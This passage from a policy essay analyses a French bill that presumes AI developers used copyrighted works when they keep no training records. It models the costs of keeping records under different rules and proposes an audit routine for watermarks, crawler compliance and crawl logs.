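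Industry groups also warn that some models could leave France, although Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA*, notes that the groups named no models. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright* (2026) reports warnings that the wider European proposal would place crippling burdens on European companies. A developer can withdraw from one country much more cheaply than from the whole EU, so the threat to leave is a stronger argument against the French bill than against an EU rule.

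The threshold deserves more criticism than the bill's supporters give it. The photographer suspects a developer because the face in the fake resembles her portraits, but dozens of other photographers have taken the senator's picture. Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, proposed requiring several serious and consistent clues. Ludmann (2026), in *Amendement N° AC5*, proposed letting an author whose style a system imitates send a request to the developer, and applying the presumption if the developer refuses or ignores it for 60 days. The second idea is better because an honest developer can easily avoid the presumption by checking its records and answering.

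*Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have lifted the presumption for any developer that meets the AI Act's transparency duties. The committee was right to reject it, because the summaries the Act requires may leave out the photographer's website. An exemption would make sense for developers that let owners look up their own works and let an auditor test the answers.

### What the presumption does to the price of a log

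Suppose rights holders bring claims over 10,000 works, and the developer used 6,000 of them. Damages are $3,000 a work, close to what Anthropic paid per book, and courts find the use unlawful half the time, so each proven use costs the developer $1,500 on average. Keeping linked records costs $2 million, the earlier estimate for five engineers. If the developer keeps no records, claimants can prove 5% of the actual uses by other means. If it keeps them, the court orders it to produce them.

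| | No records | Complete records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove use | 300 works, $0.45 million | 6,000 works and the records, $11 million |
| Court presumes use | 10,000 works, $15 million | 6,000 works and the records, $11 million |

This developer saves more than $10 million by keeping no records under the ordinary rule, but saves $4 million by keeping them under the presumption. The saving from keeping records is largest for developers that used the fewest works. One that used only 1,000 of the works would pay $3.5 million with records and $15 million without them.

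The rule fails for a developer that used all 10,000 works. Its records would only confirm the claims, so it would pay $17 million if it kept them and $15 million if it didn't. Only a fine for missing records would give that developer a reason to keep them, and the expected fine would have to exceed $2 million.

The threshold also affects the result. If claimants had to find a clue for each work and found one for fewer than 73% of them, the developer without records would pay less than $11 million, and keeping no records would again be cheaper. Thevenot's stricter test might have this effect. Under the Parliament's version, missing records trigger the presumption without any clue, which gives developers a stronger reason to keep logs.

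### A checking routine

Fines and presumptions work only if someone finds out whether the records exist and are true. An overseer with a small staff can do this with four checks.

| Check | Each round | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and verification tools | 60 items from each generator, mixed with 60 camera photographs | Quarterly, and after a major release |
| Platforms | 30 marked files posted to each, then downloaded again a day later | Monthly |
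| Crawlers | Three test websites with different refusals | Always running, with server logs read monthly |
| Crawl logs | 300 genuine visits supplied by volunteer websites | Quarterly |

Testers should use ordinary accounts and include products that other businesses built on the developer's model, since California doesn't require developers to monitor those customers. If all 60 items carry a readable mark, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the generator misses fewer than 5%. From 30 clean uploads, the overseer can conclude only that a platform fails less than 10% of the time. But platforms change their upload software often, and monthly rounds add up to 360 files a year. The camera photographs measure false alarms.

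One of the three test websites should admit every crawler, one should refuse them all and one should refuse AI crawlers by name. The open site is a control, because a crawler that never visits any of the sites would otherwise appear to comply. Each refusal should stay up for at least a month, since many crawlers don't read robots.txt every week. Operators could learn to recognise the sites and comply only there, so the overseer should use domains with real content and replace them regularly.

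Every test page should also contain a picture that appears nowhere else. If a developer offers a lookup tool, the overseer can search it for these pictures. The tool should return those that the server log shows the crawler took from the open site, and none from the sites that refused the crawler.

The developer should lodge a fingerprint of its crawl log with an independent body before the auditor names the volunteer websites. Otherwise, the developer could add missing entries afterwards. Half of the 300 visits should come from sites that had posted refusals, because a developer has the most reason to omit those from its log. The auditor should pick ten of the fetched items and ask the developer to trace each one to a dataset and a model, or to the filter that removed it. Engineers with linked records could do this in an afternoon. If the developer needs weeks, its records aren't linked,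 even if it has documented them as linked.

Two testers at $150,000 each and $50,000 for subscriptions and hosting would cost $350,000 a year. If they tested 50 companies, a fee on developers could easily cover the $7,000 per company. The routine should state in advance that after a failure, the overseer publishes the result, sends the evidence to prosecutors and tests that company monthly until it passes twice in a row. After four quarters without a failure, a company could move to two rounds of tests a year, on dates the overseer picks at random so that no company can switch marking on just for the test.
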